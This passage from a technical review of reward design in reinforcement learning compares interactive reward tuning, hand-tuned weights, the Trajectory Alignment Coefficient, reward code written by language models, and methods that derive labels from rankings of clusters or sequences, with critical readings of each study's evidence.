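The map showed two separate clusters. The user began with the larger one, on the left, which held the stiff, falling figures described earlier. The bands were narrow for nearly every part of the state, so the user did not need to watch more clips from this cluster. The weight chart suggested that high values of w₃ and w₄ were the cause. The user could rule out more than half of the map after viewing a few clips and one chart.

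The cluster on the right came from high values of w₁ and w₂, and its videos showed real attempts at the splits. Its bands were wider, so the user looked more closely and noticed two common mistakes. Some figures tipped over at the end and finished with the torso on the ground, while others bent their legs. Both mistakes were visible in the charts, as a torso height that dropped towards 0 and knee angles that moved away from 0. The user therefore filtered out behaviours with a final torso height near 0 and kept those whose knee angles ended near 0. That left a small region, in which they inspected the last few behaviours one at a time and settled on

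r = 0.2 r₁ + 0.4 r₂ + 0.3 r₃ + 0.2 r₄.

The straightness terms have a good deal of weight here, although too much weight on them caused the failures on the left. The invented clumsy splits from earlier, with feature values of 2, 0.6, −0.3 and −0.5, show how this can work. Under the tuned weights, the attempt scores 0.45, compared with −0.10 for standing still. The attempt also scored higher than standing still with weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, but bent legs and a bent torso lowered its score by only 0.08. Under the tuned weights they lower it by 0.19, which strengthens the incentive to correct the posture during training.

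The user wanted straight legs at the end of the movement. The filters can express that condition, but the reward cannot, because r₃ penalises bent legs at every step, including on the way down. The user could apply the condition when searching by eye, but the reward they ended up with is only the weighted sum that came closest to it.

The example shows that the tool can work for someone who knows it well. Shi and colleagues do not report how long the search took or how many clips the user watched, and they did not try another method on the same task.

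### A test with 200 points

To compare their method with others, Shi and colleagues used a simulation without the robot. They placed 200 random points on a plane, each representing a behaviour, and secretly picked one as the target. A point's utility is 1 minus its normalised distance from the target, so the target scores 1. The search has to find the target, or a point near it, in as few questions as possible.

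The simulated user of interactive reward tuning starts with the points divided into two clusters, picks the one with the higher average utility, divides it in two, and repeats until a single point remains. Each of the three rival methods uses one type of question from Zintgraf and colleagues (pairwise, ranking or clustering), along with their statistical model for choosing which point to show next. In the clustering method, the user sorts individual points into groups rather than choosing between two ready-made clusters.

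Shi and colleagues simulated the threshold user at noise levels of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and a Boltzmann-rational user with β at 0.1, 0.8 and 1. They ran each setting 50 times. The table gives the average utility after 15 questions.

| Type of question | Threshold user | Boltzmann-rational user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.929 | 0.904 |
| Ranking | 0.932 | 0.914 |
| Clustering | 0.934 | 0.919 |
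| Choosing between two clusters (Shi and colleagues) | 0.954 | 0.972 |

The paper reports gains of 2.6% and 7.5% over pairwise comparison. These figures look small because even poor answers score well on this scale. For points spread evenly over a square, a random guess would score about 0.5 or 0.6, depending on how one normalises the distance. The remaining distance to the target is easier to interpret. It falls by about a third with the threshold user, from 0.071 to 0.046, and by about 70% with the Boltzmann-rational user, from 0.096 to 0.028.

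The rival methods were not hard to beat, however. Fifteen pairwise questions cover about 16 points. Someone who drew 16 of the 200 points at random and always recognised the one nearest the target would score roughly 0.87 to 0.91, again depending on the normalisation. Pairwise comparison, with a statistical model choosing the points, did little better.

### Why choosing between clusters wins

Each time the user picks the better of two clusters, the search discards the other. If the clusters are equal in size, 200 candidates shrink to 100, 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and then 1, so a user who makes no mistakes needs eight choices. Doubling the candidates to 400 would add one more. Shi and colleagues report 15 questions rather than eight and do not explain the difference, though uneven clusters would make the search longer.

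The search also handles some kinds of error well, although it can't undo a wrong choice. A user who is right 95% of the time would get all eight choices right in only 66% of searches, but the last few choices are between close neighbours, where a mistake loses little utility. Early mistakes lose more, but the averages of the two clusters usually differ most at that stage, which should make those choices easier.

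Pairwise comparison did worse largely because of how the program chose the pairs. It picked each new point for its expected improvement, which is a sensible way to look for a better option but does not aim to halve the candidates. In half of the runs, the statistical model also started from Zintgraf and colleagues' assumption that more of everything is better. That assumption is reasonable for salaries and days at home but wrong for a target that may lie in the middle of a map.

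Well-chosen pairs can halve the candidates too. Suppose a user compares a point at the centre of the left half of the map with one at the centre of the right half. If utility falls with distance from the target, a user who prefers the left point must have a target in the left half, so this pair gives the same information as comparing the two halves as groups. *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (2019) bases a search method on this geometry, treating each answer as noisy evidence of which side the target is on. *As you like it* (2018) finds that adapting the pairs to earlier answers substantially reduces the number of pairs needed. *Scalable and Efficient Comparison-based Search without Features* (Chumbalov, Maystre and Grossglauser, 2019) tests such a search with real users looking for film actors.

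Shi and colleagues did not compare their method with one of this kind, so their result is good evidence for halving a known map but much weaker evidence that comparing groups works better than comparing pairs.

### What the simulated user can do

Comparing two clusters takes far more work than comparing two points, but the test counts each as one question. In the first choice, the simulated user evaluates all 200 points and averages the utility within each cluster. Eight choices take about 400 evaluations, whereas fifteen pairwise questions take 30. Averaging also reduces noise. If the errors on individual behaviours are independent, the average of 100 evaluations has a tenth of the error of a single evaluation. A real person would watch a few clips from each cluster and guess the rest, which would often be enough on a map as smooth as this one.

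The Boltzmann results are less clear because the paper does not state the scale of the returns. On the utility scale described above, a user with β = 1 who compares clusters with average utilities of 0.8 and 0.5 would pick the better one only 57% of the time. With β = 0.1 the figure is 51%, and such a user could not get anywhere near 0.972. The simulation presumably used a larger scale, so the values of β do not show how often the simulated users were wrong.

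A user who judges the cluster averages perfectly can still pick the wrong cluster. Suppose ten behaviours in a row are numbered 1 to 10, and the target is 7. If the clusters are 1 to 7 and 8 to 10, the average distance to the target is 3 in the first cluster and 2 in the second. The user picks the second cluster, which doesn't contain the target, and ends up at 8. The loss is small here because value changes gradually along the row.

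The simulation defines value as closeness on the map, so it assumes that behaviours of similar value lie close together. On a real map they might not, because the map is built with dynamic time warping and t-SNE, neither of which uses any information about value. Kompatscher and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, later found t-SNE "not ideal" for this purpose because it often separated similar behaviours. In ten cases with a known true reward, they compared clusters found on a t-SNE map with those from hierarchical clustering, which works directly on the distances and merges similar behaviours step by step into a tree. Rewards varied less within the hierarchical clusters (p = 0.0016). Hierarchical clustering therefore grouped behaviours better, but the 2024 test does not measure how much poor grouping harms the search.

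### Limits of the method

Shi and colleagues name as a limit that the reward has to be a weighted sum, which rules out some reasonable compromises. Suppose three behaviours score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two features. With positive weights that add up to 1, the balanced behaviour always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. No choice of weights makes the balanced behaviour best, so training for a weighted sum will not optimise for it. De las Heras Molins and colleagues also mention this known weakness. Fixed weights can also be inadequate. For the pirouette, Alegre and colleagues needed a high weight on matching speed at the start, to build up rotation, and a higher weight on smoothness towards the end.

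Shi and colleagues also point out that the user must be able to watch the behaviour. The method therefore suits a simulated robot, but it would not suit a program that, say, sets prices.

The remaining limitation is that users need some skill in visual analysis. People without it would need a tutorial, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that training them might take longer than answering pairwise questions. The study could not settle this because it had no human participants. All of its comparative results come from simulated users who judge cluster averages on an ideal map. Shi and colleagues nevertheless use the word "prove" in the caption of the paper's opening figure for the claim that interactive reward tuning is more efficient than pairwise comparison, and they repeat it in the conclusion. This overstates the result, because the simulation measured the number of questions, not the time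 and attention a person would spend.

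## How well do people tune reward weights by hand?

Interactive reward tuning and its visual map of behaviours are worth the trouble only if people do badly when they set the weights directly. Many practitioners set them this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports how researchers behind eight publications on self-driving said they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then watched 30 people design rewards this way.

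### Four numbers for a hungry agent

The task, called Hungry-Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent moves, eats or drinks in each of 200 steps. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and only drinking at the water ends its thirst. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger.

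Participants chose a reward for each of four situations: being both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. They also picked a learning algorithm and its settings. Rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1, in that order, were a correct answer because they count the steps without hunger, and every algorithm on offer could learn from them. The participants were mostly PhD students at four US universities, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. They had an hour, had to train at least three agents, and could win a bonus if their final agent was among the ten best.

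Booth and colleagues then computed the best behaviour under each submitted reward and checked whether it performed as well on the real task as the correct solution. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 experts (53%) had specified the wrong task in at least one layout, so a better learning algorithm would not have helped them.

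The main cause was that participants treated the reward as a rating of each moment. Most (83%) reasoned roughly that the best state should get 1, the worst −1 and the others something in between. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant settled on −1, 0.3, −0.35 and 1. On that participant's grid, the food could be up to nine steps from the water. At that distance, an agent that eats until it gets thirsty earns about 10 points in ten steps, loses 9 on the walk to the water and earns 2.7 on the walk back. That averages about 0.13 per step, and less if it gets thirsty again on the way. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking averages at least 0.17, so it scores higher by never eating.

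People did not reliably notice such mistakes by watching the trained agents. The layout changed at random with each new agent, so someone who happened to get easy layouts saw no sign of problems in hard ones. A map of behaviours would have the same limitation if it showed only easy situations.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A reward can also describe the task correctly but work well with only some learning algorithms. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely. To look for it, they retrained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and ended with one that was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had tried another reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. With the DDQN algorithm,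 one participant's discarded reward produced about 138,000 steps without hunger over all of training, while their final reward produced about 1,000.

This is a loose test, because a single win by a discarded reward with any of the three algorithms counts as overfitting. The paper's computer experiments are stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents did while learning from them. They then lowered the discount factor, which controls how much later rewards count, from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07. When they changed the learning rate instead, the correlation was 0.11.

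Someone who adjusts reward weights after watching a trained agent is tuning the reward and the algorithm together, often without knowing it. Interactive reward tuning has the same problem, because the behaviours on its map also come from one algorithm with one set of settings.

### Scoring a reward without training an agent

Training an agent after every change is also slow. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose comparing the reward directly with a person's judgements. The person first says which trajectory is better in each of a set of pairs. For any proposed reward, a program then computes the return of every trajectory and checks whether the reward puts each pair in the same order. The result is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC:

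TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs tied only by the reward, and Y₀ counts those tied only by the person. With 12 agreements, 3 disagreements and no ties, TAC is 9/15, or 0.6. If the reward also tied three more pairs that the person had ranked, TAC would fall to 9/√(18 × 15), about 0.55. TAC ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for perfect agreement.

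Muslimani and colleagues illustrate TAC with a self-driving car. A reward gives a safe trip 10 points, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 4 points, so the reward ranks it above the parked car, but most people would rather stay parked. The four options (a safe trip, staying parked, a crash and the risky drive) form six pairs. The reward ranks five of them the way most people would, which gives a TAC of 0.67.

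Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged, as it should. But the score depends on which trajectories the person has judged, so Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied set, taken from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry-Thirsty, scores from 12 such trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

### Does the score help people?

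In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between two finished rewards instead of writing their own. Many of the rewards had been written by participants in Booth and colleagues' study. The practitioners also saw a ranking of 12 Hungry-Thirsty trajectories, which the researchers presented as an expert's. With only the rewards and the ranking, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw TAC, and to 95% when they saw both TAC and a chart of the two rankings. Their workload rating fell from 3.2 to about 1.9 on a seven-point scale.

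However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's own measure of success, which the researchers also used to judge the participants' choices. Participants who always followed the score would therefore have been relying on an expert who made no mistakes. The study shows that people can use the score and that it is informative when the judgements behind it are right.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* describes a harder test, in which eleven practitioners with advanced degrees tuned the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a small craft between two flags. The reward has eight features, including changes in distance from the pad, in speed and in tilt, as well as engine use, crashing and landing safely. One of the researchers had chosen the better clip in each of 148 pairs, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. After every change of weights, all participants immediately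 saw the returns of both clips in each pair. The groups differed only in that six participants also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), a single number summarising this information.

The researchers then trained agents on each final reward and measured how often they landed on the pad.

| Group | TAC of final reward | Landings on the pad | Adjustments made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without TAC | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
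| Without TAC | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| Without TAC | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |
| Without TAC | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| Without TAC | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
| With TAC | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
| With TAC | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| With TAC | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| With TAC | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
| With TAC | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| With TAC | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |

The average success rate was 0.63 with TAC and 0.20 without it. But in the group without TAC, one person succeeded and four failed completely, so one more full success would have doubled that group's average to 0.40. The difference is significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but a two-sided test would give about 0.08. Perceived workload was about 30% lower with TAC (p = 0.02), although people still made 44 adjustments on average, compared with 50 without it.

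The table also shows that TAC is a good guide to success only for the lowest and highest scores. All three rewards below 0.5 failed, and the two highest nearly always succeeded. In between, a reward with a TAC of 0.68 never produced a landing on the pad, while one with 0.62 always did. Agreement on 15 or even 148 pairs does not guarantee that an agent can learn the task from the reward.

Some participants made plain mistakes in their final weights, even though they use reinforcement learning in their work. Two participants, one in each group, gave a positive weight to the change in distance, which rewards the craft for moving away from the pad. Another, in the group without TAC, rewarded crashing with 20 points.

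The study assumes that its eight features are enough to express what the expert wants. They are clearly enough for landing on the pad, because the simulator's default reward uses the same features and succeeded every time. Participants therefore only had to set the weights, which is the easier half of the problem. Neither study tested whether people can find the right features themselves.

### Letting training find the weights

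If people need dozens of adjustments to raise a score, a program might as well raise it for them. TAC itself is unsuitable for this because it only counts agreements. A small change in the weights usually leaves the count as it was, so the training algorithm gets no hint about which way to move. Soft-TAC, from the 2026 paper, replaces the count with a smooth curve:

Soft-TAC = average of y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)).

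G₁ and G₂ are the two trajectories' returns under the reward, y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second, and α sets how steep the curve is. With α = 1, a pair contributes 0.76 if the preferred trajectory's return is one point higher than the other's, and −0.76 if it is one point lower. Training minimises 1 minus the average contribution.

The usual alternative to Soft-TAC is cross-entropy, the Bradley–Terry loss used to train most reward models. The two differ most when the reward strongly contradicts a person's answer. If the trajectory the person rejected scores three points higher, cross-entropy has a gradient of 0.95, close to its maximum of 1, while Soft-TAC has a gradient of only 0.01. The small gradient helps if the person made a mistake, because training stops adjusting the reward model to fit an answer that conflicts with the others. But if the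 person was right, the model may never learn from that answer.

The paper proves that wrong answers do not change which reward is best under Soft-TAC if each answer is more likely to be right than wrong and some available reward fits all the correct answers. But the proof applies only as α grows without limit, and the experiments used α = 1. In that limit, the smooth curve turns back into a step, which gives training no gradient to follow.

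In Lunar Lander, agents landed on the pad 70% of the time with weights that Soft-TAC learned from the 148 comparisons, and 50% of the time with weights learned with cross-entropy, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.29). The 70% is close to the 63% for people who tuned with TAC, who saw far fewer comparisons. In two other simulations, where a neural network replaced the weighted sum, Soft-TAC's lead was not significant either. With both methods, agents did far worse than agents trained on the true reward. In Hopper, for example, their returns were about 1,000, compared with 2,540 for the true reward.

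The clearest differences come from the racing game Gran Turismo 7. For fast driving, the program learned only the weight on progress along the track and kept the rest of the reward fixed. Soft-TAC raised this weight from its default of 1 to 7, while cross-entropy lowered it to 0.5 because a few comparisons that it could not fit cancelled out the others. Lap times averaged 270.7 seconds with Soft-TAC, compared with 277.7 with cross-entropy and 276.0 with the default (p = 0.003 for both differences). The 1,429 comparisons came from recorded lap times, not from people. A person could also have tried a handful of values for this one weight, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

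Experts watched races and ranked them from aggressive to timid, which gave 118 comparisons from which Soft-TAC learned two reward weights. From the aggressive ranking, it set the collision penalty near zero and the overtaking reward at 2.7. From the timid ranking, it set the overtaking reward to zero and the collision penalty to 2.4. The aggressive agents collided and left the track far more often than the timid ones, but finished in better places. They did not overtake significantly more than agents trained on the default reward. A small number of judgements can therefore balance two features that someone has already chosen well.

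### Reward code from a language model

A language model can write the whole reward as a computer program, including the features, instead of tuning weights for given features. Eureka, which Ma and others introduced in 2023, does this in rounds. The model reads the task description and the simulator's code, then writes several rewards. Eureka trains an agent on each, keeps the reward whose agent scores best on the task, and asks the model to improve it. The method works only if the task already has a reliable score.

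In-context preference learning (*ICPL*; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the score with a person's choices. In each round, GPT-4 writes six rewards, and the person watches one video from each resulting agent and picks the best and the worst. GPT-4 then receives the two rewards behind those videos, and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes six more. After five rounds, the person picks a winner from the five best videos. Yu and colleagues count this as 49 comparisons, with nine in each round (five to find the best of six and four to find the worst of the rest) and four at the end.

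They tested the method on simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant", a humanoid and two robot hands. Each score below is the best of five experiments and can be compared only with others in the same row. PEBBLE, which learns a reward model from pairwise comparisons, received 15,000 simulated answers. For the "no feedback" column, the language model also wrote 30 rewards in total, but was given no information about the results.

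| Task | PEBBLE | No feedback | ICPL, simulated choices | ICPL, real people | Eureka, adapted to six rewards per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 | 10.86 |
| Humanoid | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 | 9.06 |
| Shadow hand | 0.25 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 | 11.53 |
| Allegro hand | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 | 25.25 |

Preferences explain little of the large gap between PEBBLE and the other columns. The gap exists even without feedback, because the language model gets a description of the task, while PEBBLE has to infer the task from answers. Choices raise the score further, but by less when real people make them. On the humanoid, the five volunteers' choices raised it only from 8.31 to 8.39. The volunteers also used a newer model, GPT-4o, which may account for part of their gain.

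Human judgement matters more when the task has no score. Yu and colleagues asked for a humanoid that jumps like a person. Many of the model's rewards produced one that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which would satisfy any simple measure of leaving the ground. In the first round, a volunteer passed over that behaviour and chose a humanoid that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never took off. By the last rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its body before jumping. Of 20 other people, 17 preferred the result to the best jump produced without feedback. All 20 judged the same two videos, so the vote doesn't show how often the method would win. Each round also required training new agents, so the volunteers waited several hours between choices.

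Recent work tries to remove the wait by replacing the person with models. In *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026), a model that can interpret video describes what is wrong with each trained agent's movement, and language models use these descriptions to choose which earlier reward to revise. People preferred the results to those of older methods in 51% to 63% of pairs, and the lower figure is barely above chance.

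*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares, under equal conditions, six systems in which language models write rewards and revise them over several rounds. It tests 30 of the systems' design choices and finds that only four clearly helped. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because most of the generated rewards are weighted sums and the models mainly adjust the weights. This is largely the same work that Booth and colleagues watched people do.

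Two of the researchers also rated videos of the trained agents. Among 67 agents that had learned humanoid tasks, nine reached at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters found the movement of all nine unnatural. A person choosing among videos would have rejected these nine, but might have missed the problem with one high-scoring agent in a simulation of a robot that scratches a patient's itch. That agent pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain, and force is hard to see in a video.

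## Can one judgement about a group replace many comparisons of pairs?

Comparing two clips labels only one pair, but judging one group of behaviours better than another seems to label many pairs at once, because a program can pair members of the two groups and mark the one from the better group as preferred each time. The usefulness of these labels depends on how similar the behaviours within each group are and how much weight training gives to a single judgement.

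### Ranking clusters on a map

Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, built a system called CLRVis on this idea. It works with single states, which the person sees as still images, instead of whole trajectories. Each round has five steps:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and the program collects 2,000 states.
2. The program places the states on a t-SNE map.
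3. The person moves the mouse over points to see the images, draws a loop (a "lasso") around each cluster of states that seem about equally good, and ranks the clusters.
4. The program labels every state in a higher cluster as better than every state in a lower one.
5. The reward model trains on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, and the policy trains on the new reward.

Four clusters of ten states make six pairs of clusters, with 100 pairs of states in each, so ranking the four clusters once yields 600 labels. At three seconds per comparison, a person would need half an hour to compare those pairs of states one by one.

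Unlike the map in interactive reward tuning, this one uses information about value. At first, states lie close together if their images look alike. After the first round, the program also uses the reward model's internal representation of each state, which draws together states that the model scores similarly. On later maps for one task, reward changed gradually from one region to the next, which made clusters easier to pick out. However, if the reward model fails to distinguish good states from bad ones, the map may mix them too, and the person is then likely to draw a loop around both.

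Zhang and colleagues had also tried asking people to estimate an average reward for each cluster, but people found this difficult. They had tried comparing only two clusters at a time as well, which worked less well than ranking several.

### What the time savings rest on

The tests used three simulated bodies with new goals. An arm (Reacher) had to reach a fixed point, a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) had to stand on its head, and a jointed swimmer (Swimmer) had to curl into a horseshoe. The baseline was a version of the 2017 training loop that compares single states. Its simulated user answered every question correctly and took three seconds each time.

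The simulated user of CLRVis clustered the points on the map automatically and dropped clusters that were small or very mixed. It then picked remaining clusters whose average true rewards were evenly spaced and ranked them correctly by those averages. Individual labels could still be wrong where clusters overlapped. A person timed themselves over a few rounds to estimate how long a ranking takes.

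The table shows how long pairwise comparison took to reach its best result and how long CLRVis took to match it. The last two columns follow from the assumed three seconds per answer.

| Task | Pairwise comparison | CLRVis | Pairwise answers | Time per pairwise answer at which the methods would tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher | 3,345 s | 1,330 s | 1,115 | 1.2 s |
| HalfCheetah | 12,489 s | 1,800 s | 4,163 | 0.4 s |

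The three-second figure comes from Christiano and colleagues, whose contractors watched short clips. People may compare two still images faster. If they took little more than a second per comparison, the advantage on Reacher would disappear, but nobody could answer fast enough to close the gap on HalfCheetah. On Swimmer, both methods soon matched an agent trained on the true reward.

Zhang and colleagues had expected pairwise comparison to match or overtake CLRVis given enough time, because the pairwise labels contained no errors. It came close but stayed slightly behind.

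A real person ranked clusters only for Swimmer and Reacher, in three training runs each. On Reacher, the resulting agents did about as well as those trained by the simulated user. On Swimmer, one round of feedback was enough, and agents trained by the person did better on average only because one of the simulated user's five runs went badly. HalfCheetah would have taken too much of a person's time, so the largest saving was shown only in simulation. No real person answered the pairwise questions either.

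Zhang and colleagues used a person's rankings to train agents on two tasks, but they describe no group of participants and did not have the same people try both methods, so they did not run a user study in the usual sense. Kompatscher and colleagues later wrote that the method "has not been evaluated by real users", which is too strong if taken literally.

### From one verdict to many labels

Suppose a person prefers a group of six behaviours to a group of four. Zhang and colleagues would label every pair with one behaviour from each group, which gives 6 × 4 = 24 labels. Kompatscher and colleagues, who compare video clips instead of still images, sample only as many pairs as the larger group has members, six here, and make sure that every behaviour appears at least once.

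Kompatscher and colleagues also tried the first rule, but found that policies often got stuck in local optima, mediocre behaviours that no small change improves. They attribute this to overfitting but give no figures. Their explanation is plausible. If training gives every label equal weight, a verdict on two groups of ten counts 100 times as much as a comparison of two single clips under the first rule, and ten times as much under the second. A few broad verdicts, such as that standing is better than lying down, could then outweigh the finer ones a robot needs to learn to walk.

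Zhang and colleagues had also run into local optima, but suspected that the states on the map were too similar. So they had the agent follow its policy for part of each practice run and then act at random, which produced more varied states. Both explanations could be true, and neither paper tests one against the other.

Both rules give every member of the winning group the same credit. Huang, Lin and Weng (2008), in *Ranking Individuals by Group Comparisons*, studied this problem for team sports, where a strong player and a weak one share the same win. One model that they discuss treats a team's ability as the sum of its members' abilities:

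P(A beats B) = (sum of abilities in A) / (sum of abilities in A and B).

In the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, an item's ability is exp(R), where R is its return. Suppose group A has returns of 3 and 0, and group B has returns of 2 and 2. Under the team model, A wins 59% of the time because of its strong best member. If people compare average returns instead, B wins 62% of the time. Someone who asks which group is better "as a whole" therefore needs to specify whether one excellent clip should outweigh a poor one.

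A program can also use the verdict without splitting it into pairs. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, average the model's scores within each group and apply the formula once to the difference between the averages. Each verdict then counts as one label, however large the groups are. This suits qualities that only a group can have, such as variety. When someone asks for random digits, a varied set is better than a row of 3s, but a single 3 is no better than a single 5, so splitting the preference into pairs would produce meaningless labels.

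### How often the labels are wrong

Suppose, in the noise model that Kompatscher and colleagues use, that two behaviours have returns that differ by 1 and that the person's impression of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The error in the difference then has a standard deviation of √2, and the person picks the worse behaviour with probability

Φ(−1/√2) ≈ 24%,

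where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

If the person now compares two groups of four whose average returns differ by 1, averaging four impressions halves the error for each group. The standard deviation of the difference then falls to 1/√2, and the chance of a wrong judgement falls to Φ(−√2), or about 8%.

Comparing two groups requires the person to watch eight clips instead of two. If all four members of a group are equally good, the eight clips could also be shown as four separate pairs, and a majority vote over those four answers, with ties split evenly, would be wrong 14% of the time. The group verdict is wrong less often because it reflects how large each difference looked, which yes-or-no answers leave out.

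Both advantages depend on the person watching every clip and on the errors being independent. For example, if every clip in a group showed the hovering robot hand from the same camera, the group would be no easier to judge correctly than a single clip.

A correct verdict can also produce wrong labels if the groups overlap, because some members of the worse group are then better than some members of the better one. The next table gives the share of such pairs when the groups' average returns differ by 1 and returns are normally distributed.

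| Standard deviation of returns within each group | Wrong labels after a correct verdict |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 8% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 36% |

With a standard deviation of 1, 28% of all labels are wrong, including those from the 8% of verdicts that are wrong. If the person judged the same pairs one at a time, about 21% would be wrong. Sampling six pairs instead of 24 reduces the number of wrong labels but not their expected share.

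These errors are also harder to average out than ordinary mistakes. When a poor clip is in the winning group, the first rule labels it better than every clip in the losing group, so those labels cannot offset one another. The reward model can learn the clip's true value only from other verdicts in which that clip, or clips like it, are in a different group.

### How much one verdict tells

If a program picks two groups and the person only says which is better, the answer carries at most one bit of information, just like an answer about two single clips. Turning that answer into 24 labels adds no information about the person's taste. Four clusters can be ranked in 24 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits, even though it yields 600 labels.

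The person can reveal much more by forming the groups themselves. Ten behaviours can be divided into a better six and a worse four in 210 ways, so one division can carry up to 7.7 bits, but the person has to judge all ten to make it carefully. CLRVis saves time because the person looks at a few states in each cluster and relies on the map for the rest, so the extra labels are only as good as the map.

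A simulation by Kompatscher and colleagues supports the view that derived labels are less useful than direct answers. When each method was limited to the same number of labels, agents trained on groups chosen by an algorithm did worse than agents trained on single pairs (p = 0.035).

New judgements should help more than extra labels derived from old ones, but the evidence for this is also limited. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a model that interprets images ranks robot behaviours in place of a person. On a door-closing task, collecting five rankings per round instead of one raised the average success rate from 25% to 62%. Most of the gain came from one of three runs, which went from 0% to 100%, while another stayed at 10%.

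### Reusing earlier answers

A program can also derive labels from ordinary pairwise answers. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, the program can assume that they prefer A to C, a property called transitivity. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses this property in a method called SeqRank. The person compares each new clip with the one before it in the sequential version, or with the best clip so far in the root version.

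In root comparison, a new clip that loses adds only one label. A new clip that wins must also be better than every earlier clip, so its win adds a label for each of them. With M clips in random order, the expected number of labels is

2(M − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M)).

Ten answers about 11 clips therefore give 16 labels on average, and the yield approaches two labels per answer as the sequence grows. The yield approaches 1.39 for sequential comparison. Independent pairs always give one label per answer, though they cover almost twice as many clips with the same number of answers.

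Many of the labels share a clip, so they are not independent. Hwang and colleagues prove that the reward model still converges, and that their bound on its error on new data shrinks as fast for root comparison as for independent pairs, and somewhat more slowly for sequential comparison.

With a simulated user who made no mistakes, root comparison raised the average success rate on six robot-arm tasks from 66% to 82%. Sequential comparison reached only 67%, even though it produced more labels than independent pairs. The advantage of root comparison may therefore come partly from showing the best clip repeatedly, not just from the number of labels.

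Hwang and colleagues also tested the method with 35 people. Five of them trained a simulated runner from scratch with 200 answers, and root comparison led to 48% more reward than independent pairs. The other 30 gave 20 answers each to improve agents that had already trained on simulated feedback. Participants rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale, giving independent pairs 2.20, sequential comparison 3.00 and root comparison 3.93. They found it convenient to compare each clip with their favourite, which they already knew.

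In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) go further and build a complete ranking. The person compares a new clip with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on until its place is clear. Ranking 100 clips this way takes at most 573 answers and gives labels for all 4,950 pairs. The same number of answers about independent pairs would cover 1,146 clips, so the method gives more detail about fewer clips. Choi and colleagues also tried limiting the number of answers per list and starting several lists, which brings in more clips.

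The reward model can learn something about the strength of preferences from such a ranking. If C is better than B and B is better than A, then C must lead A by more than it leads B. Pairs that share no clips do not reveal this.

Transitivity is a weaker assumption than the one behind cluster labels, because it doesn't require the members of a group to be alike, but it can still fail. A person may judge by speed in one comparison and by posture in the next, and a single wrong answer can put a clip in the wrong half of the list, which mislabels many pairs. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may not be transitive, but report that their method also worked with noisy answers and with real people.

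### Letting people choose what to label

In CLRVis, the person also decides which states to judge, a task that active learning gives to an algorithm. Bernard, Hutter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Visual-Interactive Labeling with Active Learning*, compared people with algorithms at this task, using images of handwritten digits. Sixteen participants with backgrounds in visualisation or data analysis chose images from a map, nearly always a t-SNE map. The program labelled each chosen image with the correct digit and trained classifiers to recognise the rest. For comparison, sixteen active learning strategies chose the images instead of a person.

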